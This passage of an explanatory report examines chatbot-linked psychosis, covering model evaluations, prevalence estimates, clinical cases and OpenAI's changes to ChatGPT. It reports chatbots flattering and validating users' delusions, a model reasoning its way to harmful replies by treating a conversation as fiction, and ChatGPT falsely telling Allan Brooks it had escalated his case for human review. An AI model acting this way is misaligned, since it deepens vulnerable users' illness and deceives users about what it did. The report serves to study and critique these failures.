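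Longer conversations separate the models more clearly. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models at the start of a conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116. The simulated user believed that observable reality was a computer simulation, as Eugene Torres had. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest and that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. These differences support Nicholls's view, quoted by PC Gamer, that the reinforcement of delusions is "a preventable alignment failure, not an inherent property of the technology".

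*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, sent one a day, from a simulated user who is stressed and short of sleep and slowly becomes psychotic. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat the situation as a mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, GPT-4o on day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26. Four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did.

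Models that recognised the problem did not always advise the user to step away from the chatbot. GPT-5.1 Instant never did, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues thought Haiku was too quick to treat the user's experiences as a medical problem, since on day 3 the user had reported only mildly odd ones. The script was fixed, so the user got worse however well a model replied, and the study cannot show which approach would have helped a real person.

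*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest test of newer models. It used 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users who had experienced delusions, and had each model write its own reply to every user message. The table shows how often the replies contained delusional material, which includes claims of sentience and mystical themes as well as direct agreement with a delusion.

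| Model | Replies with delusional material |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |

The drop from 86% to 50% for what was largely the same model should be discounted, because the researchers had chosen these stretches for their bad original replies and a second attempt was almost bound to look better. Comparisons among the rerun models are more reliable. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-5.4 did much better than both. But a model with a low score isn't necessarily safe. A small Qwen model produced delusional material in only 13% of its replies, but when users talked about harming themselves or others, it discouraged them only 5% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

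A larger Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it replies, which gave the team some evidence about Howard's idea that the model is continuing a story. The reasoning often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. In one case, the reasoning was that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the narrative. The user had been discussing AI sentience and may not have known that the model was treating the conversation as fiction.

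Longer conversations also made the replies worse. For GPT-5.4, adding 100 messages of earlier conversation raised the share of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after the team adjusted for how much delusional material the chatbot's earlier messages contained. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. Someone who tries a chatbot for ten minutes will therefore tend to see it at its best, while the people in the chat logs had often used theirs for months.

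## Who is vulnerable and how common the problem is

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Lewis's case counted against the idea that ChatGPT harms only people of low status. One successful person with a chatbot-linked delusion would refute that idea, but Lewis is a weak example because no one has established that he had a delusion or that ChatGPT contributed to one. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a later report by doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a clearer case. A 26-year-old medical professional came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She was hospitalized even though she had worked with large language models and, according to her doctors, had a firm understanding of them.

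One case can't show how common the problem is, though. Even if successful people had a tenth of everyone else's risk, a few would still develop problems, and the public would hear about them first because they are well known. One case also can't establish a cause, since the same person might have fallen ill without a chatbot.

### How many cases to expect by chance

The sceptical writer who expected some first psychotic episodes to coincide with ChatGPT use by chance was John David Pressman (2025), in *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*. Pressman cited a figure of 122 million daily users from the statistics site Demand Sage, but did not work out how many coincidences that implied. The US National Institute of Mental Health estimates, in the guide that defines psychosis, that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop it each year. Multiplying those rates by the number of users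 gives the first episodes to expect in a year if ChatGPT had no effect at all and its users were typical of the population:

| ChatGPT users | At 15 per 100,000 | At 100 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 122 million a day (Pressman's figure) | 18,300 | 122,000 |
| 200 million a day (approximate, August 2025) | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| 800 million a week (October 2025) | 120,000 | 800,000 |

Even the smallest number works out at about 350 people a week, which is enough to sustain regular news coverage. By comparison, Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a republished investigation by the British newspaper The Observer, counted 26 lawsuits and reported cases by April 2026. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected another 376 self-reported cases.

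But most of those 18,300 people would have used ChatGPT for things like recipes and emails. The cases in the press involve people who talked to a chatbot for hours a day, often about their delusion. If one daily user in a hundred is that absorbed, between about 180 and 1,220 of them would have a first episode each year by chance. The number of reported cases is roughly similar, so coincidence could still explain many of them. However, the one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and the count of reported cases is surely incomplete.

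The base-rate argument shows why many stories together are still weak evidence, but chatbots could nonetheless cause harm. If ChatGPT raised the risk of a first episode by 10% among Pressman's figure of 122 million users, between 1,830 and 12,200 more people would fall ill each year. A hospital that normally treats 100 first-episode patients a year would then treat 110 at most. Its yearly total would vary by about ten anyway, so every hospital in the country could miss the increase.

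Researchers could get better evidence by following a large group of people who are well at the start and comparing those who become heavy chatbot users with similar people who don't. They could also use dated chat logs to check whether the long sessions came before or after the sleeplessness and strange beliefs. The most convincing test would be for a company to randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot. If one group later showed more signs of psychosis, the users' own vulnerabilities couldn't easily explain the difference. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

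*AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), a web supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a different reply. It describes a hypothetical man, John, who agrees that flattering people on the edge of psychosis is harmful but tells his friends in that state that they are geniuses. His behaviour would be bad even if all of them had been about to break down anyway.

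This is a fair answer to anyone who uses base rates to excuse ChatGPT's replies, but it doesn't show how many people the replies make ill. On that question, the supplement relies on stories from Futurism and Rolling Stone about people with no history of mental illness or other risk factors. Pierre and colleagues are more cautious about such stories, because without a careful clinical history a reporter or a relative can easily miss a risk factor.

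### OpenAI's 560,000

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave an initial estimate that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". (Mania is a state of extreme energy and excitement, usually with very little sleep.) ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. The same signs appeared in about 0.01% of messages.

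OpenAI produces such figures by writing detailed guides to what troubling conversations look like and then estimating how often they occur. The result is a count of people whose messages looked like an emergency that week. It does not include a diagnosis, the date an illness began or a judgement on whether ChatGPT contributed. A man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and tells ChatGPT about the voices he hears could be among the 560,000. He could be counted again the following week, so multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total of people.

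Some of the 560,000 are probably not ill. OpenAI warns in a footnote that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, as with a medical test for a rare disease. Suppose, for illustration, that one weekly user in 10,000 is in such an emergency, or 80,000 people. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags six in every 10,000 other users would flag 72,000 people correctly and about 480,000 wrongly. The total would be close to OpenAI's, but only 13% of those flagged would be ill.

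The estimate could also be too low, since many people in a crisis never mention it to a chatbot. Even a large true number would not show that ChatGPT was the cause, because any service with 800 million users would receive messages from many people in a psychotic state. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which would be about 2.7 million of those users if the rate among them is the same.

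OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same number may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding them to the 560,000 would count some people twice.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figure. A member of the council that advises OpenAI on wellbeing told The Observer that the council did not know how the company had reached it. The newspaper also used the figure carelessly when it introduced its article by saying that chatbot dependence was "reportedly affecting hundreds of thousands of people every week". OpenAI had counted possible emergencies, not people harmed by dependence.

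The estimate is more useful as a measure of exposure. If the true number is even a tenth of the estimate, 56,000 people a week write to ChatGPT while psychotic or manic, and its replies to them matter regardless of what made them ill.

### A survey of blog readers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate the prevalence of AI psychosis without any data from OpenAI. His 2025 post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes a survey of his readers, which received 4,156 responses. He invited readers without telling them the subject, so that people with a dramatic story would not be more likely to answer.

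The main question to readers was whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% said yes, and together they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each reader's answer covered 150 people, or 623,400 in total, which works out to about one case per 8,000 people. Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly figure and rounded it to one in 10,000.

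Alexander tested this unusual method on traits whose true rates are known. He asked readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. Their answers implied rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. These results support the figure of 150 but give less support to the 77, because a reader can more easily be wrong about whether a friend is psychotic than about his name.

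Of the 66 descriptions clear enough to classify, Alexander set aside six that did not sound like psychosis, such as people who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. He sorted the other 60 like this:

| What the reader described | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic or bipolar illness before the chatbot | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factor; strange new ideas but otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
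| No known risk factor; apparently full psychosis | 6 |

The last row covers the cases that frighten people, which make up a tenth of the total. Alexander therefore put the rate of AI psychosis in the strict sense at about one in 100,000 people a year. That would be between 1% and 7% of all new psychosis cases each year, based on the National Institute of Mental Health's range.

The strict estimate depends on six people whom Alexander never met, so a few more reports would have changed it a lot. He also put a case in the last two rows whenever the reader didn't mention a risk factor. Friends often don't know about a diagnosis or a drug habit, so the true number with no risk factor may be smaller. On the other hand, readers couldn't report friends who hid the problem from them. Alexander offered the result only as an order of magnitude, and he knew of no other attempt to measure the problem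 at the time.

The 16 people in the third row raise the question of how to define a delusion. Psychiatrists do not normally call a belief a delusion if many people in a person's culture share it, so they do not consider all followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory psychotic. Alexander wondered how to apply this rule when a chatbot leads a thousand people to a thousand different strange beliefs. Each of them might count as deluded, even though they may all be as sane as a QAnon follower.

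### Causing, triggering and worsening

A man might have his first psychotic episode after three weeks of discussing secret messages with a chatbot. If he would otherwise have stayed well for life, the chatbot caused his psychosis. If he was already prone to psychosis and would probably have had an episode later, perhaps after a bereavement or several nights of poor sleep, the chatbot triggered it. If he already believed in the messages and the chatbot made him more certain, it worsened an existing illness.

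The chatbot may also have played no part in causing the illness. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist and computational scientist at UCSF, suggests in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026) that heavy chatbot use is sometimes a symptom. One of his patients with bipolar disorder takes a lot of showers during manic episodes, but the showers aren't thought to cause the mania.

All four versions of the man's story could leave the same chat log, because they differ in what would have happened without the chatbot. Doctors can only make an informed guess about that. The case of the 26-year-old at UCSF shows how difficult this is, even though Pierre and colleagues had her full history and chat logs.

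She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant. She had never been psychotic or manic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After being on call left her with what she called a 36-hour sleep deficit, she began using GPT-4o, partly to learn whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night using it, gave it details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy".

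At first, ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also gave her a long list of his "digital footprints" and mentioned "digital resurrection tools". As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

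Three months later she relapsed. By then her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had lost sleep on a flight, and she was again spending long hours with ChatGPT, now running GPT-5. She found this model "much harder to manipulate", but her delusions about her brother still returned, largely without its encouragement.

Pierre and colleagues read the first episode as evidence that the chatbot helped to form the delusion, rather than merely featuring in it as a television might. They accept that the second episode is evidence against this, because if she could relapse without much encouragement from ChatGPT, its role the first time may have been smaller than it appears from the logs. The relapse is less informative because the sleep loss, the stimulant and the chatbot all returned together, just as the antipsychotic stopped. Amandeep Jutla, a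 Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in her care, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

Lack of sleep comes up in case after case. Alexander says it is so dangerous for people prone to bipolar disorder because a few people become more awake with each night of lost sleep, rather than more tired. Delusions could work in a similar way. Someone who has just come to believe he is the Messiah is too excited to sleep, and the less he sleeps, the less clearly he thinks. A chatbot will also keep replying long after a friend would have gone to bed.

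Some reported cases also involve drugs. The title of a 2026 case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, identifies a substance as the cause of the psychosis and the chatbot as corroborating the delusions. Pierre and colleagues mention the case with the clearest causal link, in which a patient became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. The harm came from a poisonous chemical, so flattery or long conversations need not have played any part.

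Physical illness can also make it harder to tell what part a chatbot played in someone's symptoms. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and confusion. She had a mild fever and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents then found that she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, and that it had suggested she had supernatural powers. A reporter who saw only the chat log could easily have blamed the chatbot, but her doctors also knew about the fever and insomnia, and they ordered extensive physical tests.

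Pressman and Alexander both think isolation matters, though it is harder to measure than sleep or fever. Pierre and colleagues suggest watching for users who prefer the chatbot to other people, and for those who treat it as a superhuman intelligence or a god.

But living with other people isn't always enough. The Observer describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England with a history of trauma and drug use but not of psychosis. In the spring of 2025 he became convinced that Grok was alive, and he stopped sleeping. His partner and relatives took him to several hospitals, and between visits they encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. Nobody had told them it might be part of the problem. His doctors now attribute the episode to his long sessions with Grok.

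### Patients and hospital records

In August 2025, a few weeks after Lewis's posts, the San Francisco psychiatrist Keith Sakata wrote on X about 12 patients whose recent psychotic episodes involved chatbots. According to Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, all 12 needed to be hospitalized and had recently been using a chatbot obsessively. Many had other risk factors, including mental illness, drug use, pregnancy and infection. The 12 were a small fraction of the patients Sakata treats.

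Sakata said that people "come in with vulnerabilities" and that AI "isn't causing psychosis", but he thought it was speeding up episodes and making them more severe. In the posts that Futurism's *Losing Touch* quotes, he called AI "the trigger" but "not the gun", and listed sleep loss, drugs and mood episodes among the other factors.

He also compared chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer but do not give it to every smoker. The comparison supports a stronger claim than he seems to have intended. Doctors say that smoking causes lung cancer, so if chatbots work the same way, they cause some cases of psychosis, even though most users never develop it and those who do were already vulnerable.

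A dozen patients of one doctor can't show how common the problem is, so two research groups have searched hospital records. Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings of both. Two researchers read every note the search found. Aarhus University's *New research* (2026) reports 38 patients for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences. Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients. Another 32 patients appeared to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company.

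Dividing 11 by 54,000 would not give a reliable rate, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The notes contain only what patients happened to mention and clinicians happened to write down. Østergaard called the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but no one can tell from these records how many cases went unrecorded. He also thinks the increase over time came partly from staff learning to notice such cases.

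The second study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, appeared on 7 October 2026. After clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) reviewed records there to estimate how common AI psychosis was, who had it and what part the chatbot played. The search covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at the center, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The article describes the condition as rare overall.

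Patients in their first episode of psychosis made up 61% of the cases. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, took this to mean that such patients may be especially vulnerable to chatbots that validate distorted beliefs. The figure supports that reading only if first-episode patients made up less than 61% of everyone with psychosis at the hospital. If they made up 20%, for example, their risk would be about six times that of the other patients.

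A high share of first episodes would fit the idea that chatbots start new illnesses, but there are other possible explanations. First episodes usually come in early adulthood, and young adults use chatbots a lot. Doctors also tend to take a much fuller history from a new patient than from one they have treated for ten years, so they are more likely to learn about a new patient's chatbot use. Psychiatric News used the term "AI-induced psychosis", which assumes that chatbots cause the illness, though whether they do is the hardest question to answer.

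### What clinicians think in 2026

Clinicians are fairly sure that chatbots can worsen an existing mental illness, but much less sure that they can cause one in a healthy person. Østergaard says enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He wants doctors to ask these patients about their chatbot use, though he says his study did not establish a direct causal link.

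Sarma doubts that a chatbot could set off psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but adds that "we don't know for sure". He and Pierre prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis" to "AI psychosis". Pierre had seen only a handful of such cases by January 2026, according to UCSF (2026).

Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, gives the technology a larger role. He told The Observer that "the delusions are now happening with the machines", not just about them. He thinks companies can make this more or less likely by adjusting how flattering, personal and expressive a chatbot is. This is compatible with Sarma's view, since a badly adjusted chatbot could be dangerous mainly to people who are already vulnerable. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose much the same explanation, combining the user's weaknesses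 with the chatbot's, but call it provisional.

Some reviewers think even the claim about worsening goes too far. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, concludes that the reports so far can suggest how chatbots might cause or worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do either. That is right by the standards of a drug trial, but a doctor advising a patient with bipolar disorder can reasonably act on weaker evidence, because telling someone to sleep and put the phone away carries little risk.

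Headlines still make stronger claims than the research. The headline of Dupré (2026), *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, published on 2 October, describes chatbots as apparently "causing" serious psychological harm. The paper it covers drew on existing research and linked emotional relationships with chatbots to severe outcomes, but also noted possible benefits such as short-term relief from loneliness.

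Surveys that question people once have a similar weakness. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) compared people's risk of psychosis with how often and why they used AI, which can show whether the two go together but not which came first. Sarma's group is trying to get closer to the order of events by inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their chatbot logs, which the researchers will compare with what the clinics know about their mental health. If the logs go back far enough, they may show what a patient was typing in the weeks before anyone noticed a problem.

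## What OpenAI and the industry did afterwards

In July 2025, Jackson Doherty asked OpenAI to fix its model, and Wilkins argued that investors' money pushes AI companies to keep people chatting. Over the next 15 months, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's replies a good deal but kept tracking how often people came back. No published account attributes any of these changes to the reaction to Lewis, and some of the work had started before he posted.

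### What staff knew before the video

In March 2025 Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders started getting odd emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person did and was explaining the universe to them. Altman passed the emails to a few lieutenants. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them the emails "got it on our radar". OpenAI couldn't tell how common such conversations were, because its investigators searched chats for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

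Some employees had worried for much longer. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on an OpenAI language model, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the model answered people with eating disorders or suicidal thoughts and found some of the replies disturbing. She told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was talking about training chatbots to keep people coming back, so her remark doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had predicted delusions.

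OpenAI had also studied its users' wellbeing with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 participants who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely people use ChatGPT more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports emerged of how badly some users had fared.

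OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic April update had focused on thumbs-up ratings. The Times reported that the company had also tested several candidate versions on users. Four employees said that people liked the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI released it despite doubts from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The Times account supports the psychiatrist Nina Vasan's complaint about incentives better than OpenAI's explanation did.

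When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a March version called GG. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before. So Eugene Torres, the accountant who thought he was living in a simulation, probably had his worst conversations in May with a model that Altman had publicly criticised in April.

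By November the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters were looking for such cases, so the count doesn't show how common they are, and it doesn't establish what caused each crisis.

In June, a month before Lewis's video, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Afterwards, some of them told him about relatives and friends who had been through something similar. This is the best evidence that OpenAI already knew about the problem.

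### Break reminders and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced the break reminders on 4 August, 20 days after the video. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up suggesting that it may be a good time for a break, for a user who has been chatting for a while. One of its two buttons is labelled "Keep chatting". A user who believes the world depends on the conversation has an obvious reason to press it, and OpenAI has not published figures on how many people do.

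In the same post, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it said such failures were rare. The admission went further than its July statement to Wilkins, which mentioned only users' bonds with ChatGPT.

Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. The company also removed GPT-4o and the other older models from ChatGPT, which infuriated many users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Futurism reported that Altman agreed within a day of the launch to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

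Altman then wrote a long post about the outcry over ChatGPT 4o's removal, which Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reproduces. He thought people were more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and called the sudden removal a mistake. He also said that if a user was "in a mentally fragile state and prone to delusion", OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce that. He wrote that most users could tell reality from role-play, but "a small percentage cannot".

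These two aims conflicted because the model that people begged OpenAI to restore was the one that had reinforced delusions. The company soon made GPT-5 warmer too. It promised touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", and Futurism reports that it distinguished these from flattery.

In early 2026, OpenAI again moved to retire GPT-4o. That February, Altman appeared live on TBPN, the talk show that had discussed chatbot-linked breakdowns in July 2025. Co-host Jordi Hays told him that viewers were sending thousands of messages about GPT-4o. Altman's answer was about attachment to chatbots rather than false beliefs. Fortune (2026) reports that he didn't address the retirement directly but said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and that people had to worry about them more.

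### How much the replies improved

Paying users who kept GPT-4o sometimes got replies from a different model. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It also promised parental controls within a month. Users noticed the switching and objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that switching happened message by message and was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

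OpenAI's system resembles John Coogan's July proposal to have a second model check every reply, though there is no evidence that the company got the idea from him. The system let people keep using a model they loved, except in the conversations where it was most likely to do harm.

A larger change followed on 3 October, a date that comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing model answers, grading replies or advising on the approach. On 27 October OpenAI published the results, alongside its estimate that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania:

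| Type of conversation | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | August GPT-5 on OpenAI's automated test | October GPT-5 on the same test | Estimated fall in bad replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 50% | 97% | about 80% |

The August GPT-5's 27% is surprisingly low for a model that OpenAI launched as less sycophantic. By the company's own standard, it failed most of the test conversations about psychosis and mania. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because they were likely to cause errors, so the model's failure rate in ordinary conversations would be lower.

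On that automated test, failures fell from 73% to 8%. The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement, even though their baseline was the older GPT-4o. The two comparisons use different baselines and may use different conversations, so their results should not match exactly. But OpenAI also trained the model to follow the company's written guidelines and then scored it against them, and a model can learn to meet guidelines without giving answers a psychiatrist would approve of. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

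Steven Adler, who spent four years working on safety at OpenAI, had warned before these figures came out that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. Santa Clara University quotes his warning in a discussion of OpenAI's post. In this case, outsiders also found an improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-safety group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o that October. Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the Times that some of GPT-5's recommendations were "just truly beautifully done", but that it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Later DelusionEval results for GPT-5.4 were consistent with these findings.

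Doherty's demand was therefore partly met, at least in the text of the replies. None of these tests measured whether fewer users became ill.

### What OpenAI still counted

OpenAI said in its August post that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks. It did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because it saw this as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. But this measure also counts daily use by someone in a delusional spiral as a sign of usefulness.

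Critics had already attacked the company's priorities. Miles Brundage, formerly a senior adviser at OpenAI, said in July 2025 that AI companies were trading off work on sycophancy "against shipping new models", a remark Futurism quoted from the Wall Street Journal. Psychiatric Times (2025) called OpenAI's hiring of a psychiatrist a "flimsy public relations gimmick" and said a sincere effort would mean reprogramming chatbots to prioritize engagement and validation less. The word "gimmick" looks harsh in light of the October results, but the criticism of engagement has held up better.

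In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people who could see the message. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

About two weeks before OpenAI published its estimate of possible psychosis and mania, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. He said users would soon be able to choose a friendlier or quirkier personality, and adults would be able to have erotic conversations.

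Almost every consumer app has a target for daily users, so OpenAI's target doesn't prove that it was trying to make anyone dependent. But with HH, OpenAI put good daily-user numbers ahead of the doubts of people who read the replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no new rule that would prevent this from happening again.

### Allan Brooks and the reports that never existed

For about three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, believed he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the internet's security and that the fate of the world depended on him. He had no history of mental illness. He spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, roughly 14 hours a day. Consulting a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop believing it, a check much like the one Coogan recommended in July.

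With Brooks's permission, Adler read the whole transcript of more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) begins with what happened after Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been egging him on. Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, and it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he doubted this, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

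ChatGPT had made all of this up. It cannot start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a chat. Adler knew how these systems worked, but he found the replies so convincing that he wrote to OpenAI to check whether it had added the ability since he left, which it had not.

Lewis's screenshots show the same fault. ChatGPT produced an imitation of an archive entry when he asked for one, just as it produced an imitation of an incident report when Brooks asked for that. Brooks's case is more useful because he was no longer deluded by then and received a false answer to a sensible question about the product. Adler recommends giving ChatGPT an up-to-date list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly. John David Pressman had suggested something similar in July, a notice in the app about invented interfaces.

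Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about "a deeply troubling experience" and offered them the transcript. They told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and how to manage its memories. When he objected that he was reporting psychological harm, they sent general advice about hallucinations and suggested he give bad replies a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and got no further. Adler sympathizes with a support team that receives an enormous amount of mail, but these replies show that even a clear, calm complaint could fail to reach anyone who worked on safety.

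Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools, including classifiers that detect when the chatbot is validating a user too much, repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the company had classifiers "capable of detecting" the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". "Capable of" leaves open whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on Brooks's chat in May and ignored their warnings, or had working classifiers and didn't use them.

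OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the model responds to people in distress. In the statement she quotes, OpenAI didn't address the false reports or the support emails.

Adler's other proposals include having ChatGPT ask fewer follow-up questions and nudging users out of very long chats into new ones. Mehta and colleagues later found that chatbots tend to stay consistent with their own earlier delusional messages. Starting a new chat removes those messages from the context, unless the memory feature brings some of the material back.

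Other companies' chatbots had the same problem in long conversations. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, told the Times that in such conversations it can be hard for a chatbot to recognise that it has wandered into absurd territory. Longreads (2025), which excerpts the article, says Anthropic was working on the problem.

### Safeguards in 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes a way to carry warnings from one chat into another. When a conversation suggests a serious risk, a separate model writes a short factual note, called a safety summary. ChatGPT can consult the note if a later request looks harmless by itself but worrying given what came before. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time.

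Across separate conversations, the company reported that performance improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. It didn't give the starting points, so a 39% improvement could mean going from 20% safe replies to 28%, or from 70% to 97%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes about people in serious trouble.

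The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI does not list delusions, so a user like Lewis, who voiced no intention to hurt anyone, would probably not trigger one. The feature also makes honest answers about ChatGPT's abilities more important, because users who suspect that the system holds a hidden note about them will now sometimes be right.

Human review of ChatGPT conversations remained limited. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

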